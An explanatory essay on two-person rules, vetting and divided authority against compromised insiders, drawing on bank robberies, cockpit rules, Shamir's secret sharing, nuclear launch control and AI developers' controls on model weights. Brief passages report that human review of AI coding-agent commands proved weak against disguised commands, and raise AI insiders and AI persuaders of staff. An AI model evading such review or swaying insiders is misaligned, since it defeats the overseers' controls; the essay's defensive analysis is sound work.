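# Two-person rules, personnel reliability programs and separation of powers against compromised insiders

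## What a compromised insider is, and the three kinds of safeguard

Two-person rules, personnel reliability programs and the separation of powers are ways of arranging an institution so that no member can do grave harm alone. A two-person rule divides a dangerous act, such as opening a vault or arming a weapon, between two people. A personnel reliability program screens the people in sensitive posts and keeps watching them. The separation of powers divides a state's authority among bodies that can block or remove one another. All three guard against insiders, who don't need to break in because the institution has already given them a key, a password or an office.

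In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They suspect the same of the remaining cases, in which bulk material disappeared without anyone noticing. Hiring more guards is not a simple solution, because guards are insiders too. In one database they cite, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

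### Insiders and compromised insiders

An insider is a person with authorized access to an asset, a system or an office. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide for nuclear sites, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), lists three advantages insiders may have over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. One of these advantages may be enough. For example, a headquarters manager who seldom enters the plant can still issue a counterfeit delivery order that sends material to an outside address. Insiders can also choose when to act, or spread a theft over a long period in amounts too small for the measuring systems to detect. They may hold any rank, and the agency counts contractors, inspectors and emergency crews as insiders if they have regular access.

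Definitions of an insider differ on whether to include people who have lost their access. *Categories of Insider Threats*, a white paper from INSA, an American intelligence and security association, includes them. The narrower definition matters more for two-person rules, because these rules govern people who still have access.

A compromised insider is an insider who serves another party's harmful aim because that party has recruited, coerced, deceived or persuaded them. Many dangerous insiders do not fit this definition. Andreas Lubitz, the Germanwings co-pilot who locked his captain out of the cockpit in March 2015 and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, appears to have served only his own aim. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, treats that crash and several bank and bullion robberies as failures of the same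 kind of safeguard. The distinction still matters because the party behind a compromised insider has a plan and can approach the second keyholder as well as the first.

### Four routes to compromise

A recruited insider agrees to help, usually for money. Before the 1983 robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, an employee gave the robbers a front-door key, told them about the alarm, and identified the two guards who each knew part of the vault combination.

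A coerced insider acts under threat. In December 2004 a gang seized the families of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast. The two men worked a normal day, waited for their colleagues to leave, and then let the robbers in to take about £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of them, Chris Ward, with willingly joining the plot, but a court acquitted him.

A deceived insider does not realize what they are actually doing. The IAEA's example is an employee who gives an attacker a way into the network by clicking a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source.

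A persuaded insider knows what they are doing and has come to believe it is justified. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, working with the African National Congress, set off explosives on the reactor vessel at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant, which had not yet begun operating. Bunn and Sagan don't mention any payment or threat, and conviction seems the most likely motive, though it is hard to say how much of that conviction came from other people.

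Real cases mix the routes. The Northern Bank gang used deception to get into the officials' homes, arriving dressed as policemen, and then coerced the officials into helping them.

Insiders who take a bribe or give in to a threat generally know that they are betraying their post. Those who are deceived or persuaded may sincerely believe that they are doing right. Deceived insiders understand their duties but are wrong about the facts. For example, they may obey an order that they wrongly believe came from head office, when obeying it would have been proper if it had. Persuaded insiders may have all the facts right but have changed their minds about what duty requires, perhaps because someone has convinced them that their employer is the one doing harm.

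An honest clerk who is offered a bribe can recognize the offer and report it. A clerk who mistakes a fraudulent instruction for a genuine one sees nothing to report, and a clerk whom an outsider has won over may see silence as loyalty to a better cause. Checks for debts, drug use or a criminal record may find nothing on the second or third clerk.

Official definitions of insider threats include people who have been deceived. *NC3 Insider Threats*, a Nautilus Institute report on nuclear command and control, gives an Insider Threat Task Force definition that covers harm an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". The IAEA calls the deceived person an "unwitting insider" and keeps the term "insider adversary" for people who act with awareness and intent. The second group includes insiders who have been persuaded, whose motive is ideology, as well as people motivated by money, revenge, ego or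 coercion. The IAEA expects a non-violent adversary to give up once identification becomes likely, which is a more reasonable expectation of a thief than of someone who thinks the cause is worth a prison sentence.

### Three safeguards and one piece of arithmetic

The most direct safeguard is to divide an act among several people. Two-person control requires two authorized people, each able to notice and stop a wrong step by the other. Designers often build the rule into locks or software so that it doesn't depend on people choosing to follow it. Split knowledge applies the same principle to a secret, such as a combination, by giving each person only part of it. A quorum extends the principle to larger groups by requiring any *k* of *n* authorized people to agree, such as three of five directors.

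Another approach is to vet and watch the person. Employers check a candidate's history, health and finances before granting access, and supervisors keep watching for signs of trouble afterwards. Insider-threat programs add a system for collecting these signs across an organization and acting on them. Somebody must also vet the people who do the vetting, and this chain has no natural end. Pedersen describes this old problem with the Latin phrase for "who will guard the guardians?"

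For the highest offices, where the danger is the power to command, the safeguard is to divide that power. Pedersen traces this idea to the early Roman Republic, whose citizens elected two chief magistrates instead of one ruler so that each would restrain the other. In 1788, James Madison defended the separation of powers in the new United States Constitution on similar grounds, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition".

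These arrangements are all meant to ensure that grave harm requires more than one person to fail. This is clear for two keys or two houses of a legislature. It also holds for vetting, because an unfit person gets a key only if a screener or a supervisor has also missed something.

A simple calculation shows the attraction. Suppose that one person in a hundred would go wrong if given the chance, and that the two members of a pair fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. The chance that both fail is then

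1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

If each insider has a one in a hundred chance of being compromised, requiring a second person cuts the chance of harm to one in ten thousand. Vetting lowers each person's chance of being compromised. If better screening cuts that chance to one in two hundred, the chance for a pair falls to one in forty thousand.

Of ten thousand such pairs, 9,801 have two trustworthy members, 198 have exactly one, and one pair has none. The rule helps only in the 198 mixed pairs, and only if the trustworthy member notices the wrong step and can stop it. A partner who looks away or does not understand what the other is doing adds no safety. Pairing people also roughly doubles the chance that somebody untrustworthy is in the room, from 1 percent to just under 2.

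The word "independently" matters because the chance of two failures equals the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given the first*. If whatever turned one keyholder is certain to turn the other, the second chance is one, and the risk returns to one in a hundred, as if the second person were not there. At the Northern Bank the vault opened only if two managers worked together, and one gang held both men's families. In October 1984 two bodyguards of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, conspired to kill her. Both were Sikhs, and she had ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists that year. Engineers call such shared causes common-mode problems. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) lists them first among the objections it draws from Scott Sagan's paper on nuclear guards, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*.

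### From bullion safes to other industries

Pedersen found forms of the two-person rule in the business of looking after other people's money, about a century before the Cold War missile crews that many people associate with it. The evidence comes from court decisions, banking journals and committee reports.

His earliest case is the Great Gold Robbery of 1855. The South Eastern Railway carried Paris-bound bullion from London to Folkestone in iron safes with two locks each. According to the newspaper reports of the trial transcribed in Willmore (2025), *The Bullion Robbery on the South–Eastern Railway*, trusted employees kept keys in London and Folkestone, the captains of the company's boats also had keys, and the safes travelled in the guard's van. Pedersen presents this as an early two-person control, but it was a loose one. According to the British Transport Police, staff at Boulogne unlocked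 the safes with the captain's keys, which suggests that one keyholder was enough. On the train, the gold was protected because the keys were kept elsewhere.

Two outsiders defeated it with the help of two insiders. Edward Agar was a professional thief, and William Pierce was a ticket printer whom the railway had dismissed. They brought in William Tester, a clerk in the traffic superintendent's office, and James Burgess, a guard on the line. In 1854, after someone lost a key on one of the boats, the company had the makers alter the locks. Tester, who handled the correspondence, took the new keys to a house where Agar made a wax impression, which gave the gang one of the two keys they needed.

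To find the other key, Agar sent himself a box of bullion worth £200 and watched a Folkestone clerk fetch the safe key from an office cupboard. Some days later, while the clerks were out meeting a train, Pierce walked into the office and found the cupboard's key in its door. He took out the safe key and carried it to Agar, who made his second impression. Agar then rode in Burgess's van several times, filing the copies until they fitted. On the night of 15 May 1855, the gang took gold worth about £12,000 from the boxes and left lead shot in its place.

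Burgess had thirteen years' service and a good character, and the police learned nothing by questioning him. The truth emerged only because Pierce kept money that Agar, by then convicted of another crime, had meant for the mother of his child. Nobody had forced the locks; two employees had joined the thieves, and a third had left a key in a cupboard door. The railway afterwards built vans so that gold would no longer travel with the guard, according to the Science Museum Group's page on one of the boxes, *Bullion box containing lead shot*.

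American safe-deposit companies developed the practice further, largely because they feared lawsuits. In 1878 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania found that a Pittsburgh company had failed to take ordinary care of a customer's safe, which somebody had opened with a key and emptied. A thief would have needed both the company's key to the vault and the customer's key to the safe at night, but only the customer's key during the day, when the vault stood open.

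In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants often handled both keys to a safe-deposit box, sometimes out of the customer's sight. It advised companies never to keep a key to a box after renting it out, and to open and close the vault only with two people present. In 1914, in a case before the US Supreme Court, a company described boxes that opened only with two keys or two combinations, one held by the customer and the other by the company. Pedersen concludes that this was normal practice by then. One company's brief is weak evidence of industry practice, though it is consistent with the committee's advice.

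After that, Pedersen found nothing until a 1962 presidential memorandum about locks for nuclear weapons. He theorizes that the guardians of other valuable or dangerous things copied the banks. The resemblance is real, but he found no document in which anyone outside banking credits the banks, and independent invention would explain the resemblance equally well.

The two-person rule has spread. Casinos have people from separate departments agree on a count of cash or chips. Drug manufacturers send two employees into the vault that holds controlled ingredients, and one verifies the weight that the other records. Software engineers have built systems in which two administrators must make the same change before it takes effect. Biological laboratories have resisted the rule, and many of their scientists regard a compulsory second person as costly and insulting.

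The early bankers wanted honest and prudent staff. Pedersen found no sign in their documents that they had considered what such an employee would do if a gang held his family. The documents don't mention persuasion by a convincing argument either. To judge such a safeguard today, we therefore have to ask how it performed in past cases, when an insider went wrong and a colleague, a screener or a rival authority had the chance to intervene. The answer will always be incomplete because, as Pedersen points out, nobody can count the acts that a two-person rule prevented. It is harder to judge whether the same safeguard would hold if one persuader, human or AI, worked on many insiders at once.

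## Deciding which acts need a second person, and how to divide them

A second person costs time and wages, so an institution has to choose which acts deserve one. Pedersen reduces the design to three questions: who threatens the asset, how to build the control around that threat, and how to keep the people who operate it from misusing their own access. A designer can work through them in six steps:

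1. List the dangerous acts, and rank them by how hard they are to undo and how far the harm would reach.
2. Trace every path by which one person could carry out each act.
3. Choose a way of dividing the act.
4. Decide who may serve as the second person and what that person must know.
5. Decide what happens when the two disagree or one of them is missing.
6. Keep a record that neither of them can change alone.

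### Listing the acts

A second person matters most for an act that nobody can undo and that would harm many people. A bank can easily reverse a mistaken payment between two of its own accounts, so a monthly audit may be enough there, but nobody can recall a secret once an outsider has copied it. Sometimes it is cheaper to make an act reversible than to add a person. For example, a bank can hold large transfers for a day so that its staff have time to notice a bad one.

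The list should also include acts that look harmless but could hide a theft. In 2011 the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a two-person rule for plants that handle sensitive nuclear material. According to *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism* (Lyman, 2013), the rule would have covered moving the material, sealing containers and taking inventory. A thief who seals a container or counts the stock alone can conceal what is missing.

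The staff estimated that the rule would cost $165,000 at the three most sensitive facilities and about $550,000 at eight others. In 2013 the commissioners demanded a formal cost-benefit analysis, and the staff postponed the rule indefinitely. Lyman, who works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects that nobody can sensibly estimate the dollar value of preventing the theft of bomb material. The objection is fair, but it applies to every safeguard against a rare disaster, so it doesn't help a regulator decide which ones to require.

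### Tracing the paths

The official procedure is only one way to carry out an act. A technician who services the lock may be able to open it, and so may whoever keeps the spare key or the backup copy. The gold thieves of 1855 got one of their keys through a clerk who handled the letters about altering the locks.

Computer administrators are easy to overlook because they maintain the system rather than use what is in it. Terry Childs, a network administrator for San Francisco, alone held the passwords to the city's computer networks. In 2008 he locked the city out of them for weeks, and at first he refused to give up the passwords even after his arrest. Requiring two signatures on a payroll change would not have limited this power.

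Edward Snowden, who gave journalists classified documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, had worked as a system administrator. Lyman writes that the agency apparently had no two-person rule for access to highly classified information and, after the leak, promised to introduce one. Under such a rule, an administrator cannot access sensitive files until another authorized person agrees. Lyman wrote only months after the leak and does not describe how the agency carried out its promise.

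If one administrator can switch off the software that enforces a two-person rule, grant a colleague's permissions to a false account or erase the log, that administrator can still act alone. Changing the software, its permissions or its log should therefore also require two people.

Contractors and automated accounts need tracing too. In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. Such a key lets software send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors used models outside their assigned work, and the path stayed open for several weeks. They did not copy the models, and a rule requiring approval for copying would not have stopped them, because using a model takes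 a different path from copying it.

### Five ways to divide an act

| Form | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous presence: both people stay throughout | A wrong step at any point, if the other person understands it | Two people's time, and one attacker can seize both |
| Two keys: the lock needs both | One person opening it alone, or the theft of one key | Either person can block access, and the lock cannot control what happens once it is open |
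| Split knowledge: each person knows part of a secret | One person using or revealing the whole secret | One forgotten part can make the secret useless |
| Sequential approval: one person asks and another agrees later | A bad act that is visible in the request | Delay, and approvers who stop reading |
| Quorum: any *k* of *n* people must agree | Up to *k* − 1 compromised people and up to *n* − *k* absent ones | More people to train, vet and protect |

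Designers often combine these forms. A vault that needs two keys stays shut until both keyholders arrive, and a simultaneous-presence rule then requires both to stay while it is open.

Two people who stay together can watch each other more easily, but they are also easier to threaten together. Pedersen describes a security consultant's routine for opening a credit union, a kind of member-owned bank, that avoids exposing both employees at once. One employee goes in alone to check the building while a colleague watches from outside and stays on the phone with them. The first employee must come out and give an agreed signal before the colleague enters. A robber waiting inside finds only one of the two people needed to open the vault, and the other is free to call the police.

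Sequential approval is usually the least demanding form because the approver can be elsewhere and needs only a minute for each request. It is also the form most easily done out of habit. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged its employees' review of commands proposed by an AI coding agent to be weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. This is probably because reviewers become less careful when almost every command is harmless.

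### Sharing a secret without revealing part of it

Quorums are awkward to build with ordinary locks. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. Every group of five must lack the key to some lock that any sixth scientist can open. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

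Shamir's solution replaces the keys with points on a curve. Suppose that the secret is 5 and that any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

*y* = 5 + 3*x* (modulo 11).

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret is the value of *y* where *x* is 0. Each person receives a different point on the line:

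- At *x* = 1, *y* is 8, so the first share is (1, 8).
- At *x* = 2, *y* is 11, which leaves remainder 0, so the share is (2, 0).
- At *x* = 3, *y* is 14, which leaves remainder 3, so the share is (3, 3).

Two points determine a line. From (1, 8) to (2, 0), *x* rises by 1 and *y* changes by −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. The secret is the value at *x* = 0, which is 8 − 3 = 5. Any other pair of shares gives the same answer.

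Someone who holds only (1, 8) knows that the secret plus the slope equals 8 modulo 11. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 8, a secret of 1 a slope of 7, and a secret of 10 a slope of 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Since every slope was equally likely at the start, all eleven secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. Cutting a secret into pieces protects it much less, because a person who knows half of a six-digit combination has only 1,000 possibilities left to try instead of a million.

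For larger quorums, Shamir uses curves that take more points to determine. Three points determine a parabola, for example, so a parabola gives a three-person quorum. In general, a quorum of *k* needs a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 with random coefficients.

The scheme also helps against a thief who collects shares over several years, because the organization can keep the secret and draw a new line through it. With a slope of 7, the new shares are (1, 1), (2, 8) and (3, 4). A thief who combines the old share (1, 8) with the new share (2, 8) gets a flat line and the wrong secret, 8. Changing the line only helps if the thief has not already collected enough shares from any one line to find the secret.

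Even when a key is divided into shares, one person may still be able to use it alone. Shamir suggests that a company could require three shares to sign a check and give each executive one share, each vice-president two and the president three. This is convenient, but it lets the president sign alone. Whoever deals the shares also knows the key, and any machine that combines them holds a copy. Shamir's check-signing device makes a temporary copy and then destroys it. He notes that the device needs no guarding against inspection, because it stores no secret between uses. The company would still have to guard against a repairer altering it to keep a copy.

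Quorums protect part of the internet's naming system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Pedersen reports that ICANN, which coordinates the system, has divided a recovery key among people from around the world. At least five of them must combine the shares on their smartcards to rebuild the key.

### Security and availability

Requiring more people makes an act harder to misuse but also harder to carry out when it is needed. Suppose that each authorized person has a 1 percent chance of being compromised and a 10 percent chance of being absent, that all these chances are independent, and that compromised people can choose a time when they are all present.

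Under a two-of-two rule, insiders can misuse the act with a probability of 0.0001, as calculated earlier for a pair. Both people are present with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so absence blocks the act 19 percent of the time.

Under a two-of-three rule, misuse requires at least two compromised people, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Absence blocks the act only if at least two people are away, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The same method gives the figures for one person and for three-of-five.

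| Rule | Probability that insiders can defeat it | Share of the time that absence blocks the act |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.01 | 10% |
| Two of two | 0.0001 | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.00001 | 0.9% |

Adding a third keyholder to a pair, so that any two of the three can act, triples the chance of defeat but makes blockages almost seven times rarer, which is worthwhile for most acts. Requiring three of five keyholders makes both defeat and blockage less likely than with a pair, but the institution must train and vet five people, and the chance that at least one of them is compromised rises from about 2 percent to 4.9 percent.

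A compromised insider may also do harm by refusing to approve an act. Under a two-of-two rule, either person can block the act every time. Shamir warns that such vetoes can paralyze a group. He recommends requiring approval from *k* of *n* people, with the numbers chosen so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block action.

Like the earlier figures for pairs, these are too optimistic if a single cause can make several people fail at once. A snowstorm can keep all the keyholders at home, and adding keyholders doesn't help if the same manager can order any of them to agree.

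### What makes a second person real

A second signature adds little if the signer cannot judge the act. Pedersen quotes a military paper on biological security that calls for two people "of equal experience, training and qualification". Equal qualification matters most when the dangerous step is technical and an untrained observer would not recognize it.

The second person also needs their own source of information. An approver who reads only the first person's summary can't check the act itself, and a compromised insider will make that summary convincing. Pedersen describes a stricter system that the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built for administrators. Two administrators independently make the same change on separate copies of a computer system, and the software accepts it only if the results match.

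To test the software, the researchers asked users to create a back door, a hidden way into the system, without telling them what kind. No two users made the same one in the same place, so the software detected them all. This is good evidence that it works against administrators acting separately, but two who had agreed on a back door could evade it by each making the same one.

Even a competent and well-informed second person must be free to refuse. According to Pedersen, on EgyptAir Flight 990 in 1999, the pilot Gamil el-Batouty waited until a senior pilot had left the cockpit and then ordered a younger first officer to leave. Alone at the controls, he put the aircraft into a dive that killed more than two hundred people. Institutions that want juniors to resist such orders have to tell them beforehand that they are allowed to refuse, and protect those who do.

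Finally, the first person should not choose the second, because a compromised insider could pick a friend, a subordinate or an accomplice. Casinos often have a cashier and a member of the state's gaming commission observe the counting of money. The two have different employers, so neither can easily reward or punish the other.

### Two people in the cockpit

The Germanwings crash of March 2015 led to a dispute about who can serve as a second person. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines had strengthened cockpit doors against hijackers. Crew outside could open the door with an emergency code, but a pilot inside could override it and disable the keypad for up to five minutes, in case hijackers had forced someone to enter the code. When the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, used this override to keep him out.

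Before the crash, US airlines already had another crew member enter the cockpit whenever one of the two pilots left. According to Pedersen, Canada's regulator ordered the practice within days, and the US regulator soon made it compulsory. The European Aviation Safety Agency only recommended it, but most European airlines adopted it.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents 38,000 European pilots, objected that the rule brought people into the cockpit who could not fly and whose background checks might be less strict. Pilots made up 86 percent of the respondents to a survey by the European agency, and most of them rejected the rule. Many said that it created more risk than it removed. In late 2016 the agency proposed letting each airline decide, after screening its pilots psychologically, whether to keep two people in the cockpit.

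The pilots knew the cockpit better than anyone, but they were also the people the rule was meant to guard against. A cabin attendant may be unable to tell a dangerous descent from a normal one, but can open the door for the captain without knowing how to fly, as long as the pilot at the controls cannot prevent it.

The worry about access is more persuasive, because the rule gives attendants a chance to do harm that they would not otherwise have. Pedersen cites a count of 416 deaths in deliberate crashes between 1976 and the Germanwings disaster, and he reports none caused by an attendant standing in for a pilot. That favors the rule, although attendants have had far fewer opportunities than pilots. Psychological screening is a doubtful replacement, since Lufthansa, the airline's parent company, had recorded Lubitz as "100 percent fit" to fly.

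### Disagreement and the record

Most dangerous acts should go ahead only if both people agree. But when delay is dangerous, one person should be able to act alone. If one of two operators wants to shut down an overheating machine, waiting for the other to agree could cause an accident. A designer can handle both cases by requiring two people to start a dangerous process and allowing either to stop it.

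If the second person refuses, someone has to settle the disagreement. If the first person can ask another colleague instead, a compromised insider can keep asking until somebody agrees. It is safer to send the dispute to a person neither of them chose, and to record the refusal as well as any later approval. An emergency override may still be necessary, but it lets one person bypass the rule, as it did in the Germanwings cockpit, so using it should set off an alarm elsewhere and lead to a review.

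The record should show who requested the act, what the second person saw, what that person decided and what happened next. Nobody whose actions it covers should be able to edit it alone. Even when an act is irreversible, the record can reveal earlier attempts and may deter an insider who fears identification.

### Two-party approval for AI model weights

AI developers now apply these ideas to model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's controls, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

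Anthropic (2026), a page that collects the versions of the company's safety policy, includes a plan published in October 2024 to end standing high-level access to its model weights. Employees would instead get temporary access with as few permissions as possible, after giving a reason, responding to a prompt on a hardware security device and getting another employee's approval. By February 2026, Anthropic listed a second employee's approval among the controls it had in place for weights and other sensitive resources.

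This is sequential approval, which is well suited to stopping an outsider who has stolen one employee's account. Anthropic claims less protection against its own staff. The February report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that the company's current security standard covers, and defines them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, it includes the people who would use the approval procedure. The second approval may still stop some of them, but Anthropic says that defending against such insiders would take more security investment than it has made so far.

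Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. This removes ways to reach those systems without requesting approval.

Other developers have published less detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. The entry doesn't specify how many people must approve or how OpenAI chooses them. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework raises its security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insider threats, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

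The most demanding proposal is in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It recommends stronger controls for any developer whose AI can automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. Under these controls, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on or monitoring of everyone up to the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. The company itself plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behavior by both human and AI insiders. It recommends the wider controls to the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

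## How two-person control works for nuclear weapons

Controls on nuclear weapons have to stop an improper order to fire and let a proper one through within minutes, because a force that cannot fire when ordered may tempt an enemy to attack. Delay matters much less for a bank vault, which can stay shut for a morning with little loss.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and must never detonate otherwise, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons. People in the field call this the "always/never rule". *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it as a difficult balance between opposed outcomes.

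Any safeguard against an unauthorized launch can also delay a genuine order, and there is little time to correct the problem. The US Congressional Research Service reports that a missile from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in perhaps half that. Some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) points out that every nuclear-armed state strikes a slightly different balance between preventing unauthorized launches and ensuring authorized ones. At one extreme, according to War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, a state could build a "dead hand" system to ensure its missiles launch even if its leaders are dead. At the other extreme, a state could store its warheads apart from its missiles. A rogue crew could then do very little, but an authorized launch would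 take much longer.

The Pentagon requires that, before a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a crash. Engineers can test electrical parts against limits like these. The handbook gives no comparable limit for deliberate misuse, and it is hard to see how anyone could test a person's loyalty in the same way.

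### Working on the weapons

Most people who handle American nuclear weapons store, move, inspect or repair them and never receive a launch order. The two-person rule governs their daily work. The U.S. Air Force's (2020) nuclear safety rules forbid anyone to be alone in a "no-lone zone", an area that contains a weapon or one of its critical components.

Each of the two people must be approved under the personnel reliability program, trained in nuclear safety and assigned to the task. Each must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. Pedersen notes that an earlier report for a Navy weapons center did not mention the ability to spot a wrong step, so watching a colleague may once have been enough. Anyone who sees a wrong step must act at once to stop it and then report it.

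A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, even if no tampering took place. Anyone who detects a violation must report it. Losing sight of a colleague for a moment is acceptable if the colleague could not have reached anything important. For example, in a group of three or more, one person may go alone to a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon.

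The Air Force also restricts who can work with whom. The guard who controls entry to the zone cannot serve as the partner of someone inside. Two people with only interim approval cannot form a pair, and a visitor without approval needs two escorts who understand the task. Where two combination locks protect an entrance, no one may know both combinations. The people who store and keep count of the tamper-evident seals may not install them.

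An emergency can justify departing from the two-person rule, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency. Even in an emergency, firing a weapon requires a valid order, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023).

### From the order to the launch

The United States has 400 land-based nuclear missiles in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, according to Stars and Stripes (2025), a newspaper that covers the US military. Two officers at a time staff each of the underground centers that control these missiles, called Minuteman IIIs. In outline, a launch takes five steps:

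1. The president proves his or her identity with a code and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces.
2. The officers in a launch center hear an alarm and receive a coded message, which both of them must authenticate.
3. They unlock a small safe and take out the launch keys.
4. They operate the launch controls together, which sends a "launch vote" to the missile.
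5. A second crew, in another launch center or in an aircraft, sends its own vote.

The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* and the National Park Service, which looks after a retired launch center, both describe consoles with two keys 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both. The commander called out the codes, and the deputy checked and repeated each one. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* describes a more recent Air Force procedure in which the crew must use four hands to turn a key and three switches at the same moment.

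One crew cannot launch a missile alone. Other crews can see its vote to launch, and must start blocking the launch if they have no authentic order. The Air Force's safety rules normally require that at least two launch centers can monitor each missile and stop it from launching. A single crew also cannot block an authorized launch for long, because several others can override it. If every crew on the ground failed, an aircraft could launch the missiles.

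This arrangement combines a two-of-two rule inside each launch center with a quorum of crews outside it. A missile squadron has five launch centers. With the earlier independent chances of 1 percent for compromise and 10 percent for absence, both officers in a given crew are compromised with a probability of 1/10,000. There are ten ways to choose two crews from five, so the chance that at least two crews are wholly compromised is about

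10 × (1/10,000)² = 1/10,000,000.

If each crew member is absent 10 percent of the time, both members of a crew are present 81 percent of the time. The chance that fewer than two of the five crews are complete is 0.19⁵ + 5 × 0.81 × 0.19⁴, or about 0.6 percent, compared with a 19 percent chance that a single pair is incomplete. The quorum therefore improves both "always" and "never". A missile base would tolerate only a far lower absence rate, but the quorum would still do better than a single pair.

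The one-in-ten-million figure is much less trustworthy, because the officers live on the same bases, receive the same training and report to the same commanders. A convincing forged order would also reach every crew at once, and honest officers would obey it, so authenticating the message matters more against that danger than the number of keys.

### What the second officer checks

The second officer checks whether the order is authentic, meaning its codes show that it came from someone entitled to send it. The second officer also monitors whether the other crew member is following the procedure, but neither of them checks whether the order is wise.

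This task is narrower than that of a pair of technicians, who must understand the repair well enough to recognize a wrong step. Launch officers cannot judge a decision to attack in the same way. They receive a coded message underground, have no independent information about the crisis behind it, and have a few minutes to act. If each crew decided for itself whether to launch, an enemy might also doubt that the missiles would be used. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has said that the whole system is "not designed to debate the decision."

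Members of the armed forces have to obey only orders that are legal and come from a competent authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, doubts about legality are more likely to lead senior officers to consult the president and change the order than to lead anyone to refuse it. Those discussions would take place well above the launch crews. Crew screening also makes refusal less likely, since Wiese reports that it is meant to remove people who might not turn their keys when ordered, as well as people who might turn them without an order.

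Two-person control over a launch protects the president's decision from everyone below, but not against a bad decision by the president, who needs nobody's agreement. The political scientist Peter Feaver told PBS that there is no two-man rule "at the very top". If someone deceived or persuaded a president into ordering an attack, the order would be authentic, and the crews that carried it out would be doing their duty.

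### Submarines and bombers

Pedersen summarizes the submarine procedure from *Managing Nuclear Operations*, a 1987 Brookings Institution study. The whole crew hears an announcement that the boat has received a launch order. Two teams of officers then verify the order, and neither team includes the captain, the navigator or the weapons officers. After that, crew members with no part in the launch sequence hand over the keys to those who need them.

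A submarine launch involves more people than a launch center does, and the captain cannot confirm the order alone. The people who could use the keys also have to ask for them from others who have no use for them. But everyone on board serves under one captain and depends on the same radio messages, so crew members are probably less independent of one another than their number suggests. Crews in separate launch centers at least don't work side by side.

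Air Force rules allow a pilot with full approval to fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. There is no second person in the cockpit to notice or stop a wrong step, so the protection has to come from a code that the pilot does not yet have.

### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock, built into a nuclear weapon system or attached to it, that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy issued a memorandum on fitting these locks to nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. Pedersen quotes the four aims in an attached paper by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner:

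- to protect the weapons from a single "psychotic" person;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to prevent American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
- to make the weapons useless to any group or foreign power that seized them.

The first locks were ordinary combination locks that needed two codes. To change the codes, one man set half of the new code and another set the other half. Later locks were electromechanical, and a two-person team opened them with a portable box.

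Two keys divide the power to use a weapon among the people on the spot, who can use it if they all agree. A coded lock also requires a code held elsewhere, so even if an outsider has bribed, threatened or persuaded an entire crew, the crew cannot enter the code unless someone has sent it to them.

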